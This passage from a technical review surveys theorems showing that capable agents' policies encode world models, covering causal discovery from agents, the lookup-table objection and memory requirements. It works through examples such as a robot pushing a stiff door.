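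The exceptions covered by "almost all" are less of a problem. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable controls only how widely another varies around zero, and the utility is the sum of the decision and the second variable. Changing the first variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so nothing about the first variable can be learned from the best policy. This requires an exact balance, and an environment drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of meeting it. Environments near the exceptions are more common. If a variable barely changes the average utility of any decision, its influence can be undetectable from a policy with even a small regret.

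The observer's choice of variables also limits the result. *An Illustrated Summary* points out that one could question the same agent about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover a different graph each time. The agent itself may divide up the world in another way. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) consider how a system could find suitable variables in raw data such as images. They argue for asking separately whether the data determine the objects, their attributes, the causal graph and the effects of actions. Often the data determine these only up to harmless changes, such as swapping the labels of two objects or rescaling a measurement. Their paper clarifies what a causal world model is but does not weaken the conditions under which an agent must have one.

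### Agents that act on their environment

Theorem 1 excludes agents whose decisions affect the variables that determine their utility, which rules out most of the regulators that interested Conant and Ashby. A heater, for example, changes the indoor temperature. The theorem can cover the heater only if the observer already knows how the weather and the heater setting together produce the temperature, because the utility can then depend directly on the weather and the setting, with no temperature variable in between. The observer then recovers only the probabilities of the weather from the agent's choices.

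Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop this assumption, since it mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, where mediation means that a decision affects the utility through the environment. They also show that one such agent can be enough to recover the full causal model of an environment with several agents. The best policies for the other agents can then be derived from that model.

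An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an algorithm that recovers the probabilities for all variables except those the decision directly affects. The observer must already know which variables those are, what else influences them, and with what probabilities they respond. The direct effects of the agent's own action, which a regulator would seem to need most, are therefore an input to the method. The agent must also be optimal; the paper leaves agents with some regret to future work.

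Another condition is that no single decision is best for every combination of values of the other variables in the utility function. Even the workshop paper's own example of mediation fails this condition. In it, an agent gains utility from wet grass and loses some by using a sprinkler, so for any given state of the grass, leaving the sprinkler off is best. A heater with a fuel bill fails for the same reason. One could build the sprinkler's known effect into the utility function, but that would turn the problem back into one that Theorem 1 already covers.

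When an agent acts repeatedly, the method can also recover an action's effects on the next time step, though the observer must still know its effects within a step. The algorithm treats the previous action as part of the environment and examines how the agent chooses the current one. If the environment works the same way at every step, this gives the transition function, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. However, the algorithm relies on choices that are optimal for the current step's reward, and an agent that plans further ahead may choose differently.

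## What the behaviour of agents with many goals reveals about their environment

If an agent can pursue many different goals in the same environment, its choices reveal how that environment works, even when it plans many steps ahead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an observer can use these choices to reconstruct the environment's transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. By "world model" they mean an approximation of this function. Their theorem varies the goal in a fixed environment, whereas the 2024 theorem on causal models varies the environment.

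### Extracting a probability from an either-or goal

The environment has finitely many states and actions, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never randomises. Its simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

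The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, and each push gets it through with probability P = 0.3. The observer, who doesn't know P, gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 25 times, coming back after each success, and getting through either at most k times or more than k times. The two options require different first actions, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen. The robot can always get back to the door eventually, so its chance of success with each option depends only on P and k.

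The chance of getting through at most 6 times is 0.34, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.51. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates P as 7/25 = 0.28. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could fall between 0.24 and 0.32.

Each try adds two simple goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first action adds one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

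√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error bound is 0.1. Halving it requires a depth of 201. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs a depth of 501 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Even an agent that usually fails therefore reveals an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 at great depth.

Rare events are harder to recover. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An optimal robot would choose "at most k" for every k, as it would if the door never opened, so it can meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the door has a 1% chance of opening.

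The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals, about n/2 of them for each transition. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) builds on this by stating the guarantee separately for each transition, using only the goals that concern that transition, because real agents do not perform equally well on everything. An agent's behaviour could then reveal an accurate model of some parts of its environment and not others.

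### Agents with one-step goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching the target, but not how good that chance is. If pushing and waiting were equally likely to get the robot through the door, either choice would be optimal, whether the probability was 0.01 or 0.99. The choices of an optimal one-step agent therefore do not constrain any single transition probability.

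An observer may still learn something from these choices, since the robot pushes only if pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting. But the observer can't predict the next state from this comparison of two actions.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each amount of training, they trained 10 agents on different data and averaged the results.

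Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, and with questions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

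For the most trained agents, asking deeper questions reduced the error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. Each agent had learned an explicit model from its training data and planned with it, so ever deeper questions would recover that model, including its mistakes. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, but because each agent already had a model, the experiment cannot show whether an agent trained without one would develop it.

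### New goals and new environments

An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach new goals than to adapt to new environments. Suppose that wear and heat are both part of the state of the earlier machine, whose worn bearings make it overheat. For some action, the transition function might give a 27% chance that the machine will next be worn and hot, 3% for worn and cool, 14% for sound and hot, and 56% for sound and cool. An agent that knows such probabilities for every action can plan for any goal. It can do so without knowing whether wear causes heat or heat causes wear, because the probabilities, like the maintenance records, are consistent with both.

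The direction matters when someone else changes the machine, for example by fitting a new bearing. If fitting a bearing were one of the agent's own actions, the transition function would already include its effects. That function therefore contains causal knowledge only about what the agent can do.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. They combine two theorems about rather different agents, since the 2024 theorem covers a single decision that does not affect the relevant parts of the environment. Still, the example shows that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing the full causal graph.

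### Randomising, partial observation and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens three of the theorem's assumptions, each with a different trade-off.

An agent that flips a fair coin between the two options of an either-or goal can do so without knowing P, and it still succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, whatever P is. The proof for randomising agents therefore requires a failure rate below 1/2. It also gives a looser bound on the error, though the bound still shrinks as 1/√n. For P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the error is at most 0.18 when δ = 0 and 0.28 when δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for an agent that never randomises.

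Partial observation adds nothing further to the bound, which holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it has made all 25 tries, so only the first action requires any knowledge of P. The agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals refer to the true states.

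Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When all states look alike, the agent's choices don't affect its observations, so it can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

The third change reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. The original goals combine a huge number of sequences, one for every order in which the successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one success or s failures in a row. For the robot at the door, the probability is 0.3 for one success, 0.343 for three failures in a row and 0.240 for four, so an optimal robot prefers the failures when s = 3 and the success when s = 4. The observer can infer from these two choices that P is between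 0.276 and 0.318.

With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The proof covers only agents that do not randomise and, if they are not optimal, have a failure rate below 1/2. In the original either-or goals, the better option always has at least an even chance of success. To pin down P more closely with the new goals, the observer has to ask about longer runs, such as ten successes in a row or 34 failures in a row, each of which has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. An agent that learns from its successes would therefore have almost no opportunity to learn which run is likelier.

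### How much one goal reveals

Most agents do not have to handle such a strange collection of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent sees the state, has no memory and never randomises. They prove that the agent's policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

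The proof works by counting policies. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign an action to each state. Before seeing the policy, the observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves 1 in 5²⁰ of the possible environments, which gives the observer 20 log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information.

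The answer is the same for any reward function that does not give every state the same reward, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time. But 46 bits is very little compared with a full model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 19, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1), so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them.

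Those 46 bits are the information needed to specify one policy out of 5²⁰, and they need not amount to a model inside the agent. A policy that takes the same action in every state also carries 46 bits, because it is optimal in only about one environment in 95 trillion. An observer who is told that this policy is optimal learns a lot about the environment, but the agent may be as simple as the constant regulator that satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model would take, and they leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

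### The lookup-table objection

The theorem about many goals has the same problem. The observer can extract a model from the agent's policy, but this does not mean that the agent stores a model or uses one to choose its actions. A lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and situation would also meet the theorem's conditions.

The table would not have to be very large for the goals used in the proof. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 tries, there are about 50,000 either-or goals, and each needs an entry for its first action. Another 400 entries could give the action to take in each state to reach any other state. The agent would never calculate a probability or predict what happens next.

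This objection has two good replies. First, the information must come from the agent, since the observer uses the same method for every agent and environment and starts with no knowledge of the probabilities. Whoever or whatever filled in the table had to get the answers right. Second, a table for all goals up to depth n would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A real agent that could handle all of them would have to work out its answers in some more compact way.

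Neither reply shows that the agent has a model it can use. A row of 26 answers that switches from "more" to "at most" at k = 7 is arguably a clumsy way of writing down 0.28. But an agent that only looks up answers in the table cannot use that number for anything else, and it has no answer for a goal that is not listed. With a model, an agent could plan for the new goal. The table can be any size because the theorem puts no limit on storage, unlike Wentworth's, in which what the regulator keeps (M) contains no more information than it needs. Even a compact way of finding the answers could be something other than a model of the transitions.

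Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also do not claim to show what the agent knows about its environment. They nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that a model must be encoded in the activations of any sufficiently capable agent, since its policy is a function of those activations. The claim about activations is true only in a weak sense, because the activations produced by one goal determine one action, and an observer has to combine the agent's responses to many goals to obtain a model. The theorem shows that training a general agent is at least as hard as acquiring the information in a world model, but it does not show how the agent holds that information.

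### What an agent must remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* comes closest to answering the objection, because it includes a theorem about the agent's memory. It also allows the agent to randomise and limits only the agent's average regret (here, the failure rate averaged over a set of tests). An agent may therefore fail some tests completely, as the agents in the experiment did. The disadvantage is that part of the error in the recovered transition function no longer shrinks with depth. If the average regret is 0.02, for example, one version of the error bound never falls below 0.03.

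When the agent cannot see the full state, each test specifies a series of actions and an event in the agent's future observations, and the agent bets on whether that event will occur. This avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's result, where success depends on states the agent may never be able to identify.

Even-odds bets do not reveal the probabilities. Suppose a hidden switch makes all later lights red with probability r and green otherwise. Whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, the better side of any such bet is the one that wins if the lights are red, so an agent could make every bet correctly without knowing which value is right.

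Bets at many thresholds solve this problem. In each, the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery whose known chance of winning is the threshold. An optimal agent switches to the lottery once the threshold exceeds the probability of the event. With K evenly spaced thresholds, the mean squared error of the observer's estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. For an optimal agent and ten thresholds, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one threshold, the observer learns only whether the probability is above or below one half, and the bound rises to 0.5. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the ticket prices in Wentworth's rich set of games.

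The theorem about memory concerns two histories that end in the same observation. Suppose an event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other. The right bets are then opposite, and each has a margin of at least 0.25 over an even chance. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet or randomise in the same way after both. If the probabilities are exactly 0.75 and 0.25, the right bet wins 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%, so a wrong bet has a regret of (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or 2/3. However the agent bets, its average regret over the two histories is at least half of that, or 1/3.

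If the agent's memory merges two such histories in 10% of all evaluation cases, its overall regret must be at least 0.033. In general, the minimum is q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ), where q is the share of all cases with such a merger and γ is the margin. Conversely, if an agent's measured regret is below 0.033, such mergers at this margin must occur in less than 10% of cases.

Because the last observation is the same after both histories, the agent must store the difference between them in some internal state. The theorem does not determine what form this memory takes. An agent could record its entire past and use a lookup table to find the right bet for each recording. If we also require that memory make no distinctions beyond those needed for confident bets, any two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must have the same memory up to relabelling. This is close to Wentworth's result,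 but there M has to distinguish posteriors, while here memory has to distinguish only histories that require different confident bets.

The same reasoning applies to an environment that switches between regimes. If the right bet on an event depends on the regime and the last observation doesn't reveal the current one, the agent has to remember which regime it is in. *What Capable Agents Must Know* compares such persistent variables to emotions, but the proof shows only that the agent must keep track of the regime when it affects a confident bet.

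What an agent must remember depends on which tests the evaluation includes. Two histories may imply very different futures, but if no test concerns that difference, q and the minimum regret are both zero. The agent can then merge the histories in memory and still score perfectly on every test.
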